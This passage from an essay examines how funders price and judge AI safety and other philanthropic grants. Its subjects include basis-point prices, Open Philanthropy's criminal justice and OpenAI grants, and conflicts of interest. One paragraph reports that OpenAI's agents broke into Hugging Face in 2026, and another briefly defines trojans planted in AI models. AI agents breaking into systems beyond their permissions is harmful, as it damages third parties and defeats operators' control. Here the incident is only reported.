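| Reduction in risk, recalculated | 0.16% | | 0.05% |
| Reduction in risk, as published | 0.081% | | 0.52% |

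Neither of Sempere's published totals matches its inputs. His single guesses multiply to 0.12 × 0.30 × 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.16%. He published half that, which is exactly the result of also multiplying by the 50% starting chance. But the starting chance doesn't belong in the product, because the 0.05 is already a rise of five percentage points, from 50% to 55%. The averages of his ranges multiply to about 0.05%, a tenth of the total he published for them, which looks like a slipped decimal point. He then valued GovAI using a reduction of 0.72%, which neither calculation gives.

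The published ranges make GovAI look six times better than the single guesses do, but correcting the calculations makes it look three times worse, mainly because he had lowered his guess about GovAI's influence. The ranges also imply that the true reduction could easily be anywhere from 0.0006% to 0.2%.

Readers can check the arithmetic and find these slips because Sempere wrote down every step. They can also replace inputs they disagree with. For example, someone who gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving before 2030 gets a result five times as high.

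The calculator doesn't help estimate GovAI's influence, which matters most. Sempere chose five points mostly because Allan Dafoe, GovAI's former head, had become head of long-term strategy and governance at DeepMind. Sempere called this estimate very crude and could imagine a better one below half a point or above five. The model also leaves out any harm GovAI might do, and any good it might do if AGI arrives later or somewhere else.

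### The price of a basis point

A funder needs a price to decide whether a reduction in risk is worth paying for. Sempere used $100 million to $1 billion per basis point, a range the researcher Linchuan Zhang had proposed from a gut feeling about the grants available. At that price, GovAI would be worth $7.2 billion to $72 billion using the published figures, or $500 million to $5 billion using the corrected figure of five basis points. Both ranges are far above GovAI's cost, so the errors didn't change his conclusion that it was an outstanding opportunity. But using this price to show that a grant is good is partly circular if the price comes from grants that people already think are good.

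In *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, Sempere later reviewed other ways to set the price. The last column of this table shows what each price implies per life saved, assuming extinction would kill all 8 billion people alive today and counting only those people.

| Where the price comes from | Price of one basis point | Price per life |
|---|---|---|
| All the money available for reducing existential risk, divided by all the risk | $5.4 million | $7 |
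| The AI safety community's effect so far | $1.8 million to $1.25 billion | $2 to $1,600 |
| Zhang's sense of the available grants | $100 million to $1 billion | $125 to $1,250 |
| A worldwide emergency project | $3 billion | $3,750 |
| Open Philanthropy's last dollar | $20 billion | $25,000 |

The lowest single price comes from imagining that funders spend all their money and reduce the risk to zero. With $10 billion and a 20% risk, for example, they would pay $5 million for each of 2,000 basis points. Sempere thinks funders should be eager to buy at such a price. His upper limit is the cost of the emergency project, which would employ 10 million to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years to prevent an otherwise certain catastrophe. He argues that anything much more expensive couldn't solve the problem even if all of humanity worked on it.

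Open Philanthropy's price is higher still. Its researcher Ajeya Cotra said that staff valued saving the world at about $200 trillion, or $20 billion per basis point of risk reduction. They were estimating the value of the last dollar the funder would spend on catastrophic risks, to learn whether that work could usefully absorb all of its money. They based the estimate on research into faster responses to new pathogens, treated the result as a conservative lower bound, and thought work on AI was currently more cost-effective.

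If only people alive today are counted, the research costs $25,000 per life saved, about six times what GiveWell expects to pay with the nets it funds in Congo. A donor who gives great weight to future generations would still prefer the pathogen research, so the estimate depends as much on the donor's worldview as on the research.

Sempere thinks people have confused what a basis point is worth with the least they could pay for it. He estimated that good headphones gave him $6,000 to $100,000 of value, but he wouldn't pay $6,000 because excellent ones cost less than $500. A funder with limited money should look for the cheapest basis points. If it can buy them for $5.4 million each, GovAI's five basis points are worth about $27 million. The 2018 grant of $430,000 would still be worth more than it cost if it deserved more than about a sixtieth of the credit for GovAI's work.

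The row for the AI safety community comes from an estimate of what the whole field has achieved. Sempere assumed that 300 to 10,000 people had worked for three to seven years each, at $70,000 to $150,000 a year, and had together reduced existential risk by 0.01% to 2%. He found it easier to imagine the effect of a whole field than that of one researcher. The highest price in the result is about 700 times the lowest, and SoGive, the charity evaluator that commissioned the work, doubted all four inputs. He also counted only the good the field had done, though he thought its overall effect could be negative because people close to it helped create DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

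The review's arithmetic is also inconsistent. It reports that default settings in a model by the research group Rethink Priorities imply a 0.6% cut in risk for $8 billion to $20 billion, and converts this to $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point. But 0.6% is 60 basis points, so the price would be $133 million to $333 million per basis point. Either the percentage or the price must be wrong, and which one it is determines whether the project looks like one of the best available or an ordinary one.

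Economists can estimate the value of reducing AI risk without evaluating any particular project. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) summarizes a cost-benefit model by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, in which the United States should spend 1–8% of its GDP each year on reducing AI risk. A simple calculation shows why such models give large numbers. If a life is worth $10 million, close to the value US agencies use, then reducing everyone's risk of death by one basis point (0.01 percentage points) is worth $1,000 to each American, or about $340 billion in total. Such estimates support spending more on AI safety, but they don't help funders choose between two research groups.

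### Counting researchers instead

Other people have used units closer to what a grant buys. *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* describes a blogger's survey of readers with experience in AI alignment, with 50 usable answers out of 61. Respondents compared projects, including giving $1 million to a smart grantmaker who shared their values, with a program such as MATS producing one more technical alignment researcher. The median answers implied that an extra researcher was worth $125,000. Dividing respondents into policy and technical people, or giving more weight to the most experienced, made little difference.

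Critics pointed to the exchange rates between projects, which valued a 5-percentage-point improvement in US AI policy at 65 researchers, or $8.1 million. One commenter thought this was absurdly low for a government that can make binding rules for the leading AI companies and has a $6 trillion budget. Another replied that the best think tanks ask for only $2 million to $5 million and seem influential, so $8 million might buy that much. Commenters also disagreed about what 5 points meant. The survey defined it as moving US policy from the middle of the range of likely outcomes to the 55th percentile, with each respondent deciding what counted as a good outcome. A commenter who read this definition still found the improvement hard to value.

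The exchange rates also have a statistical problem, because they compare medians from different questions. Suppose one person values a think tank at 1 researcher and a video channel at 10, a second values them at 5 and 1, and a third values them at 10 and 5. Both medians are 5, so the two projects look equally valuable, even though two of the three people value the think tank at least twice as highly as the channel.

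A commenter familiar with MATS noted that a researcher was worth four or five times what it costs to add one place to a MATS cohort. This doesn't necessarily mean MATS should expand, because the survey question was about a typical graduate, and a larger program may have to take weaker applicants. The reading and courses that prepare people to apply also cost money. The commenter replied that mentors look for different things in applicants, so an extra place doesn't just go to the next-best person on a single list.

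The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, commissioned a more elaborate model. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023) measures programs in quality-adjusted research years. One unit is a year's work by a research scientist of average ability on a subject as relevant as adversarial robustness (making AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them). A professor's year counts as ten units, and a PhD student's as a tenth of a unit. Work loses 20% of its value for each year it is delayed, so a research year eight years from now is worth about a sixth of one today.

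The simplest example is a $200,000 program for ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, and anyone who does would work for 58 years on a relevant subject instead of an irrelevant one. The program produces 10 × 0.02 × 58 = 11.6 research years, or 58 per $1 million. The modelers then added career prospects, ability, the relevance of the research, and a discount for later work.

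| Program | Cost | Research years per $1 million, from costs and numbers of students alone | After adding careers, ability and relevance | After discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, for high school students | $9 million | 15 | 340 | 4.7 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 190 | 1,000 | 19 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 520 | 2,800 | 140 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 560 | 18,000 | 340 |

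The final estimates for the four programs differ by a factor of about 70, but their order is the same in every column. Research stipends were already ahead when the modelers considered only costs and student numbers. This makes the ranking more believable than the size of the gaps, though the student group would come first if later research counted for much less than the model assumes. The summer course was the Center's own program, which it had already replaced.

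The modelers compared these programs with paying one scientist to work for a year on trojans, which are hidden behaviors planted in an AI model. They estimated that this would yield 170 research years per $1 million. They counted one year of the scientist's work as 84 years because they assumed that the scientist had ten times the average ability and worked on a subject ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. A reader searched the code for the tenfold ability assumption and couldn't find it.

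The Center also estimated that a $5,200 social event at a machine learning conference was about 170 times as cost-effective as paying the scientist. It credited the event with about half a research year per attendee, which surprised another reader who had looked at the code. The Center warned that most of its assumptions were first guesses, and that plausible disagreement about which research is relevant could change the results by a factor of 1,000. The unit also doesn't count policy work.

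### From estimates to grants

No one has built an equivalent of GiveWell for AI safety. Trazzi (2025), in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, asked for estimates such as how much $10 million to an organization would reduce extinction risk. Michael Dickens, who makes such estimates himself, replied that the inputs would be made up, readers would disagree about them, and changing them would radically change the results. He still thought people should try more often. Claire Zabel, who works on AI safety at Open Philanthropy and used to work at GiveWell, added that estimates in AI go out of date quickly. GiveWell can use a study that took eight years, while a line of AI research can go out of fashion in a few years. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, does use cost-effectiveness estimates for AI grants.

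In April 2026 Austin Chen, who works at the funding platform Manifund, wrote in the same thread that he and Marcus Abramovitch had published an analysis of AI safety channels on YouTube, and that Manifund had no others planned. They measured viewing time per dollar, adjusted for the quality of the audience and of the message. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* soon used a figure of this kind, about 120 minutes of viewing per dollar, as part of the case for training 20 more creators. Viewing time is easy to count, but nobody has estimated how much safer two hours of viewing makes AI.

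The clearest evidence of how much such numbers influence grants comes from Open Philanthropy's cutback after the crypto exchange FTX collapsed in late 2022. The collapse wiped out a major funder of work on catastrophic risks, and Open Philanthropy's own assets had fallen, so it paused most new commitments in this area until it could set a higher funding bar. Open Philanthropy's *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (2023) explains how Karnofsky and his staff set that bar. They ranked nearly every grant from the previous 18 months, along with some by FTX-linked funders, by asking which of any two they would make if they could make only one. Team leaders ranked their own grants using rough impact estimates and intuition, and Karnofsky merged the lists, mostly deferring to the leaders.

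They then sorted the grants into tiers and looked at how much each bar would cost. They wanted to spend the money over 20 to 50 years, and decided to fund everything in the top four tiers and some grants in the fifth. About 40% of the funder's past spending in this area would have met a fourth-tier bar, and 70% a fifth-tier bar. Karnofsky stressed that the rest hadn't been bad grants.

Karnofsky wrote that the ideal method would be to estimate how much each grant reduces existential risk per dollar. He had tried this and seen others try, but no attempt had produced a recommendation he believed or understood well enough to override his informal judgment. He thought that doing it well enough would take much more time, which staff should instead spend finding and evaluating grants.

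## The charge that the approach is unaccountable

Karnofsky ranked grants by informal judgment because he had never seen an estimate of existential risk that he trusted more. Outsiders can't inspect that judgment, and some of them call the approach unaccountable for four reasons. They say that no failure seems to count against a funder that expects most of its grants to fail, that nobody outside can check reasons that staff never write down, that grants go to friends and a narrow circle, and that wealthy donors set public priorities without anyone's consent. Publishing an estimate helps with some of these complaints much more than with others.

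### Whether failure can count against the method

A funder that expects nine grants in ten to fail learns almost nothing from one failure, but it can learn from many grants if it decides beforehand how many successes to expect. Suppose it funds 20 projects, expects 20% of them to pass an early milestone within three years, and promises to close the program if fewer than two do. If the 20% figure is right, the funder will wrongly close the program about 7% of the time. If the true figure is 5%, it will close the program about 74% of the time. Enormous successes are too rare for a test this small, so the milestone has to be something more common, such as a regulator adopting a method.

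A program that doesn't fail can also be a mistake if the money would have done more good elsewhere. This is the main criticism of Open Philanthropy's work on criminal justice reform. The United States has about two million people in prisons and jails, a much larger share of its population than most countries. Open Philanthropy spent about $200 million on reform between 2013 and 2021. In 2015 it hired Chloe Cockburn to run the program and described its expansion into the field as substantially a bet on her.

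*A Critical Review of Open Philanthropy's Bet On Criminal Justice Reform* (Sempere, 2022) estimates what a campaign to reform the whole system would pay for each healthy year of life, using a range for every input.

| Assumption | Range |
|---|---|
| People in prison | 1.5–2.5 million |
| Cut in that number if the campaign succeeds | 25–75% |
| Healthy years lost per year in prison | 0.2–6 |
| Years by which the campaign brings reform forward | 5–50 |
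| Chance of success | 1–10% |
| Share of the credit left after other funders and activists | 50–100% |
| Cost | $2–20 billion |

Multiplying the first six inputs gives the healthy years gained, and dividing the cost by that total gives $1,300 to $290,000 per healthy year. The same method gave $90 to $800 for the Against Malaria Foundation. Because the ranges don't overlap, Sempere concluded that the foundation's nets were better, even though both estimates were rough.

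Sempere first reported an average price of $76,000 per healthy year, and commenters pointed out that this was the wrong average. Suppose $1 million is equally likely to buy 10 healthy years or 1,000. The price is then either $100,000 or $1,000 per year, and the average of those prices is about $50,000. But the money buys 505 years on average, so a funder who cares about expected value should use a price of about $2,000. Sempere's corrected figure was $8,160, against $245 for the nets, which makes the nets about 33 times more cost-effective. The correction mattered more for the most promising targets, such as closing the Rikers Island jail in New York. He had put the cost of closing it at about $5,000 per healthy year. The corrected figure is $837, close to the $690 he estimated for giving cash to very poor people.

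The model leaves out government savings from holding fewer prisoners and the crimes that released prisoners might commit, and Sempere considered these omissions among its weakest points. His guess at how harmful prison is also spans a factor of 30. But even the highest figure in that range, six healthy years lost for each year in prison, gives a cost of about $2,500, ten times that of the nets.

Sempere also argued that Open Philanthropy could have seen the weakness sooner, and the funder's own figures support him. Staff valued preventing a year in prison at $50,000 and a year in jail at $100,000, and wanted at least $100 of benefit per dollar. Cockburn said in 2020 that the program scored around 250 on a scale where GiveWell's charities scored around 1,000. She thought the true figure was closer to 1,000, partly because keeping a jail bed empty for a year might be worth $250,000. Open Philanthropy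 had already announced in mid-2019 that GiveWell's charities were getting harder to beat. By Sempere's count, it then put another $100 million into criminal justice reform.

If GiveWell's charities did four times as much good per dollar, that $100 million did as much good as $25 million would have done there. At $4,100 per death averted, the price GiveWell expects for its Congo nets, the other $75 million could have averted about 18,000 deaths. The delay probably did less harm than this, because a funder can't drop dozens of grantees overnight without harming them. But the spending continued even though staff had an explicit estimate that favored other uses of the money.

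Sempere could only guess why. One possibility was that when a funder frames a program as a bet on a person, closing it means telling that person the bet has failed. He also suspected that worldview diversification had become a "peace pact" that discouraged staff from comparing causes, although criminal justice was formally part of the health and wellbeing budget. Staff told him the early decisions were based mostly on optimistic rough calculations, the value of learning about a new field, and the chance to influence other people's money and attention.

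Others replied that healthy years were the wrong measure. They thought Open Philanthropy was building a movement, much as conservative donors had done in American law, and that cheaper reforms would follow once public opinion and institutions had changed. This defense is hard to refute, since a donor can always say that the results will come later. But one person who made it also proposed testing whether the public came to associate reform with safety. This person sorted 395 of the program's grants, worth $151 million, and found that more of the money had gone to getting people out of jail than to public safety work such as helping them after release. In 2022, San Francisco voters recalled Chesa Boudin, a reforming prosecutor whom Open Philanthropy's grantees had helped elect, and many of them blamed him for crime. A recall during a pandemic is weak evidence about a national movement, but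 a funder could have written down this test in 2015.

In 2021 Open Philanthropy turned the program into Just Impact, an independent organization led by Cockburn, and gave it about $50 million for 3.5 years. Open Philanthropy's *Our Criminal Justice Reform Program Is Now an Independent Organization* explained that GiveWell's charities could absorb large sums at higher cost-effectiveness than programs for people in rich countries. Open Philanthropy also credited Cockburn's team with influencing the field's priorities and attracting other major donors. So weak results did count against the program in the end. If staff had committed in 2015 to leaving once their estimate fell below half of GiveWell's, they would have had to consider sooner whether to leave.

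### Reasons that nobody writes down

In 2016 Karnofsky warned that Open Philanthropy's write-ups, unlike GiveWell's, would not always give readers who didn't already trust the funder enough reason to trust it. He thought individual donors could choose whether to do so. But some grants, such as a grant to an AI company, also affect people who were never going to donate.

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI, then a nonprofit less than two years old, $30 million over three years. The grant was 60 times as large as Open Philanthropy's grant to MIRI the year before. Open Philanthropy (2017) explained that it expected most of the benefit to come from a partnership, since Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its safety and governance work. He planned to visit about once a week and to push for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems, and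 high-quality basic research.

Open Philanthropy argued that a small number of laboratories would matter enormously if AI transformed the world within 20 years, and that OpenAI was probably one of them. It thought planning more than ten years ahead was very hard, so it preferred being close to an important organization to betting on a particular line of research. It also said that communicating its full thinking about the size of the grant would be "prohibitively difficult".

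The prediction about OpenAI's importance was excellent, but it is much harder to tell whether the partnership made OpenAI any safer. Open Philanthropy listed the right questions for its follow-up, such as whether the partnership had concretely changed what OpenAI did. But the evidence needed to answer them is in board meetings and private conversations. Karnofsky has since said that the board seat let Open Philanthropy help with governance at a crucial early time.

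Critics think the grant looks terrible in hindsight because it gave money and credibility to a company that went on to lead the race to build powerful AI. In a forum discussion, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a defender of the grant who had reviewed messages from 2016 and talked to Karnofsky put the chance that OpenAI would not have started without it at "effectively 0%". The defender thought that without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have raised its next round and created its for-profit arm earlier than 2019, or its other donors would have given more. Someone replied that the important question was whether OpenAI would have achieved enough before its money ran out to convince Microsoft to invest $1 billion.

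If the defender is right, the money made little difference, good or bad. The case for the grant then depends almost entirely on the board seat, whose effects are the hardest to see. The defense also relies on messages that outsiders haven't read, so readers who doubt Open Philanthropy's judgment have to trust that judgment to accept the defense.

A written estimate, even with invented numbers, would have helped here because it would have had to include possible harm. Open Philanthropy's 2017 page describes the benefits at length but doesn't consider whether the grant could speed up dangerous AI. If the partnership had a 5% chance of lowering existential risk by 10 basis points, and the money and endorsement had a 10% chance of raising it by 5, the expected benefit and harm would each be half a basis point and would cancel out. If the partnership's chance was 10% instead, the grant lowered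 expected risk by half a basis point, worth at least $50 million at the prices Zhang proposed. Nobody knows which guess is closer, but a written estimate would have let critics argue about them in 2017.

### Friends and a narrow circle

On the same page, Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were also its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela. Open Philanthropy had relied largely on its technical advisers' views when it identified OpenAI and DeepMind as the leading laboratories.

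The advisers were right about OpenAI's importance, but as its employees they were poorly placed to judge whether it deserved $30 million. An adviser's knowledge of a laboratory and loyalty to it tend to grow together, so a funder can't easily find advisers who are both well informed and impartial.

In August 2017, five months after the grant, Open Philanthropy stopped publicly disclosing personal relationships with partner organizations. It also removed most of its earlier disclosures, leaving up a few that people had already discussed. Publishing who lives with whom reduces people's privacy. But internal disclosure only informs the people who approve the grant, so an outsider reading about a later grant can't tell whether the investigator and the grantee share a house.

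The ties have since become closer. The Amodeis left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, and Moskovitz invested in its first funding round. Karnofsky is now married to Daniela Amodei and works at Anthropic. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict. He no longer stands to profit from it personally, but his charity will still have more to give away if Anthropic does well.

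Some people think these ties affect who gets money. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organization because the funder serves Anthropic's interests, as Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reported in March 2026. Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses. A rejection alone is poor evidence of bias, since the funder rejects many groups for ordinary reasons, but a group that never learns why it was rejected can't tell whether bias was involved.

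Luke Muehlhauser, whose team makes the funder's grants on AI policy, answered similar claims in late 2024 in *lukeprog's quick takes*. To show that staff and grantees were free to criticize AI companies, he posted examples of such criticism that a colleague had collected. A reader noticed that some came from journalists at Future Perfect, a section of the news site Vox, and Muehlhauser confirmed that the funder had never supported Future Perfect. He also confirmed that Good Ventures didn't consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-center AI policy work. His team recommended such projects to other donors, and he said there was a shortage of promising projects, not money.

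A critic in the same discussion thought this would distort the funder's estimates as well as its grants. Staff need to stay on good terms with their main donor, so they may come to see less value in projects the donor dislikes. Muehlhauser disputed the critic's guess that Good Ventures supplied about 95% of the money the staff influenced. In 2025 about a fifth of the money Coefficient Giving directed came from other donors.

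More donors won't broaden the group of funders much if they all come from AI companies. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and many of the likely recipients examine the company's models or advise governments on regulating it. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* (2026) compares this to a drug company funding the institute that tests its drugs. Even if the drugs are good and the researchers honest, the institute becomes less able to report that a drug doesn't work.

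The essay predicts that within five years, money from Anthropic shares will make up over 40% of funding for AI safety nonprofits, and that groups that have recommended binding limits on AI development will grow more slowly than the rest. If instead more than half of the money comes from outside the industry, and the groups' findings lead to binding constraints on Anthropic, the essay's worry was mistaken.

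One recent investigation shows both the dependence and a partial answer to it. After OpenAI's agents broke into the developer site Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in researchers from two nonprofits, Redwood Research and METR, for six days. Redwood had received $36.6 million from Coefficient Giving the previous November. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* pointed out that much of the next wave of such money will come from shares in AI companies, so a crash would cut the budget for examining those companies just when scrutiny might be most needed. METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but few organizations can afford that rule without a willing funder outside the industry.

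In October 2025, Coefficient Giving acknowledged part of the problem when it said it held "a concentrated share" of philanthropic funding for AI safety and asked other funders to "correct our blind spots and make new bets".

### Priorities that nobody voted for

A funder that published all its reasons and had no friends among its grantees would still be using private money to decide which public problems get attention. The political theorist Rob Reich examines this in *Just Giving* (2018). A company that ignores its customers can lose them, and a politician who ignores voters can lose office, but a foundation has neither. It can keep its reasons to itself and pursue its founder's wishes long after the founder has died. In the United States it also gets tax advantages, so other taxpayers bear part of the cost of one donor's preferences.

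Reich nevertheless defends foundations for a reason close to Karnofsky's, which is that they can back ideas that develop too slowly for companies and governments. A foundation can run long experiments and offer the successes to the public, which can adopt them through the government or the market. The lead scanner fits this description, because regulators in each country would decide whether to use it.

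This defense works only if the public can see the results. An experiment teaches citizens little if they never learn that it failed, so Reich's argument requires more openness than Karnofsky thought practical. The defense is also weaker when a donor pays to influence the officials who would judge the experiment. The Washington Examiner reported that Open Philanthropy gave $97 million between 2019 and 2021 to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank, and supplied almost all of its funding. The center's founding director, Jason Matheny, joined the Biden White House and brought in a colleague, Benjamin Buchanan, who helped design limits on selling advanced chips to China. Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep those limits.

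In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz named Moskovitz in letters complaining that AI fellows in government might be shaping policy for their funders' benefit. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff, and that both the Biden and Trump administrations had hired AI experts under the same law. The newspaper noted that donors often support people who already agree with them. These points may clear Buchanan of taking orders, but they don't fully answer the complaint, because a donor who funds people with one view makes that view more common in government without giving any orders.

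Emma Saunders-Hastings takes the complaint further in *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022), arguing that donors can wrong people even when their projects succeed. Citizens of a democracy are supposed to settle common questions as equals, and a donor who settles one for them takes that decision away from them. A donor can also treat recipients as if they didn't know their own interests. On this view, the Congo nets could save 67,000 lives and people could still reasonably object to how the decision was made, though it would be strange to conclude that the donors should have kept their money.

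Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, thinks funding "non-majoritarian" causes is exactly the right role for philanthropy. He told Smith that he meant causes, such as global health, with a strong ethical argument but neither majority support nor a market to pay for them. The foundations Reich describes run experiments that the public may later adopt, while Berger would also fund causes that the public might never support, such as shrimp welfare. His best argument is that many of the people and animals these grants are meant to help can't vote in American elections. A majority of Americans can't consent on behalf of Congolese children or future generations, so it isn't obvious that a popular vote would be fairer to them.

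The political attacks of 2026 mostly ignore these distinctions. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026), which also mentions the OpenAI grant, reports that David Sacks, a Trump adviser, called groups linked to effective altruism part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that pushes for tougher AI regulation. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes such attacks as a way to discredit wider worries about AI before they become law. From the left, *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) accuses the movement of giving Silicon Valley's elite a justification for hoarding wealth. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argues that it has grown too close to AI companies. A funder couldn't satisfy both Sacks and Williams by changing its grants,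 because Sacks worries that the money will restrain the AI industry and Williams worries that it won't.

Putting foundations under tighter political control could make the problem worse. In a letter on the Senate Finance Committee's website (2026), senators objected to reported Treasury plans to revoke the tax-exempt status of left-leaning groups before the midterm elections. If an administration can punish foundations for their priorities, it will probably spare those whose priorities it shares.

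### What would make judgment checkable

Publishing an estimate helps mainly with the complaint that a funder's reasons are hidden. Readers found the error in Sempere's average because he had published his model. An estimate can also show that a program is falling behind, but somebody still has to act on it, and Open Philanthropy was slow to act on its own figures for criminal justice. Estimates help less with the complaint that funders rely on a narrow circle, because friends can supply the guesses that go into them. They also don't change who decides. GiveWell publishes detailed models, but its staff and donors still choose where the bed nets go. A funder can give recipients some influence by asking how they value health and income, as researchers did in Kenya and Ghana, but the funder decides how much weight their answers get.

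A funder that relies on judgment can make itself easier to check in several other ways.

Open Philanthropy's staff made about one prediction for every $1 million they granted, mostly about individual grants. Sempere would rather see forecasts about larger decisions, such as whether the funder will regret entering a field, and would let outsiders make them. He suggested that a funder offer bets to a group of trusted advisers, so that those who foresaw its changes of mind would have more money to give away. He admitted that the advisers would then profit from its mistakes. The forecasts would also be only about what the funder will later believe, which could still be wrong. But they might have raised doubts about the criminal justice program in 2017. Sempere thinks an outsider would have struggled to raise those doubts then in a way the funder found useful.

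A stopping rule needs a number, a date and someone other than the program's leader to apply it. It should also set the size of any exit grants. Sempere counted about $100 million in what amounted to exit grants for criminal justice, and doubted that Open Philanthropy would have agreed to that sum at the start.

Sempere proposed a prize for the best criticism of any large new program, with a bigger one for criticism that changes the funder's plans. In a small field, most people who know enough to compete also hope for a grant someday, so they may be reluctant to criticize the funder. The funder could let them stay anonymous, as it did for most of MIRI's reviewers, or look for experts in neighboring fields who have never applied.

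Open Philanthropy once gave a good public account of a grant that fell short. An early criminal justice grant paid the policy scholar Mark Kleiman for eight projects. The funder later reported that he had finished two, that two more were in progress, and that he had set the others aside for work it would have hesitated to fund. It said it wasn't renewing the grant partly because it lacked the staff to evaluate this kind of work. With this account, readers could dispute the decision, and at least one argued that the funder had dropped a leading expert for poor reasons. The grant to OpenAI was far larger, and in 2017 Open Philanthropy planned an in-depth review for when the three-year grant ended. In 2026 a commenter on one of Open Philanthropy's hiring posts was still asking it to reflect publicly on what had gone wrong.

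## Funding alignment research when outcomes may never be known

A funder of alignment research could publish its reasons, score its forecasts and invite criticism, and still never find out whether its grants worked. The research is meant to prevent a catastrophe. If no catastrophe happens, an observer could not tell whether the research prevented it, something else did, or the danger was never as great as people feared.

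Suppose one person thinks a research program cut the chance of catastrophe over the next century from 10% to 9%, and another thinks it did nothing. The first puts the chance of no catastrophe at 91%, and the second at 90%. If an observer thinks they are equally likely to be right, a century without catastrophe should raise the observer's confidence that the program worked from 50% to only 50.3%. A catastrophe would be a little more informative, but there might be no survivors to learn from it.

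Funders therefore look for earlier signs, such as papers, tools, trained people and money from other donors.

### How early signs can mislead

Papers are the easiest sign of a grant's success to find, but a method that makes today's models more honest may fail on much more capable ones, and nobody can test that until those models exist. A lack of papers is also weak evidence of failure. For *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) searched online for the results of small grants and at first assumed that grantees had failed if he found nothing. After following up, he learned that some had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

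When an AI company adopts a tool, that is evidence that the tool is useful, because the company's engineers have to spend time on it. In July 2023, two people with budgets from the funding platform Manifund gave $2,500 to Neuronpedia, a small project, and $25,000 to Joseph Bloom, an independent researcher. Neuronpedia and Bloom later worked together on software for studying what happens inside AI models. Manifund (2026) reports that DeepMind and Anthropic use Neuronpedia's tools. But a company may use a tool because it helps improve a product, so adoption doesn't show that the tool would catch a dangerous model.

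Training programs can count how many of their graduates work in the field. MATS, a fellowship for new AI safety researchers, reports that over 80% of its alumni now work full-time on AI safety and security. It accepts roughly one applicant in 20, so many of those people would probably have entered the field anyway. If 50 of every 100 alumni would have done so, the program added about 30 researchers per 100 alumni, and each added researcher cost about 2.7 times as much as the simple count suggests. Some alumni also work at AI companies, where it can be hard to separate work that makes a model safer from work that makes it more useful.

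Audience size is an even less direct measure of progress toward the final goal. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and new projects, gave $39,000 to Robert Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI alignment. His videos had averaged about 20,000 views before the grant, and the nine he made in the two years after it averaged 107,000. Sempere thought even 30 cents a view would be cheap, but he couldn't tell how many viewers had become researchers or donors. In the forum discussion *Review of past grants*, one person argued that a popular game about a paperclip-making AI had almost no traceable effect, though more than 450,000 people played it in its first 11 days. Others replied that they knew people who had discovered AI safety ideas through the game, and one said it had made those ideas easier to understand. Nobody had surveyed the players, so neither side could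 settle the question.

### A billion dollars and faster decisions

Funders are spending much more on this work without having worked out how to measure it. Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organizations) rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025.

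Coefficient Giving gives two reasons for its hurry. Many experts now think AI could transform the world within a few years, and the funder expects other donors to bring a lot of new money into the field. Organizations need time to hire and plan, so it thinks money they receive today is worth more than money they receive in two years.

Grants have also become larger. Resolution's $160 million grant is Coefficient Giving's biggest for AI safety so far. Staff also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks and forecasts AI progress. The Epoch grant is more than double what Epoch received from Coefficient Giving in the previous four years. Coefficient Giving says its staff often encourage grantees to propose bigger plans.

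Decisions are faster too. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, to set up an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. It approved the grant 12 days after the first conversation, under the simpler rules that let one person besides the investigator approve a typical grant.

Whether 12 days is too short depends on how much more the funder would learn from a longer investigation and how much time is left. If all the useful work has to happen within three years, a three-month investigation uses up a twelfth of that time. The delay is worthwhile only if the investigation raises the expected value of the grant by more than about 9%, which it might not do for a new institute with no results to study. If the useful work can happen over ten years, the same delay uses up only 2.5% of the time, and the case for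 speed is much weaker. Coefficient Giving says it is uncertain about timing, though it thinks most of the work is worth funding even if AI advances more slowly.

### A shortage of grantmakers or a high bar

Coefficient Giving says its main constraint is staff time. In spring 2026, staff recruiting for its AI teams wrote that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that with one fewer hire, that money would usually go unspent for another year. A former grantmaker there estimated that only 30 to 60 people in the world investigate AI safety grants full-time, and recalled seeing promising proposals rejected or left waiting because nobody had time for them.

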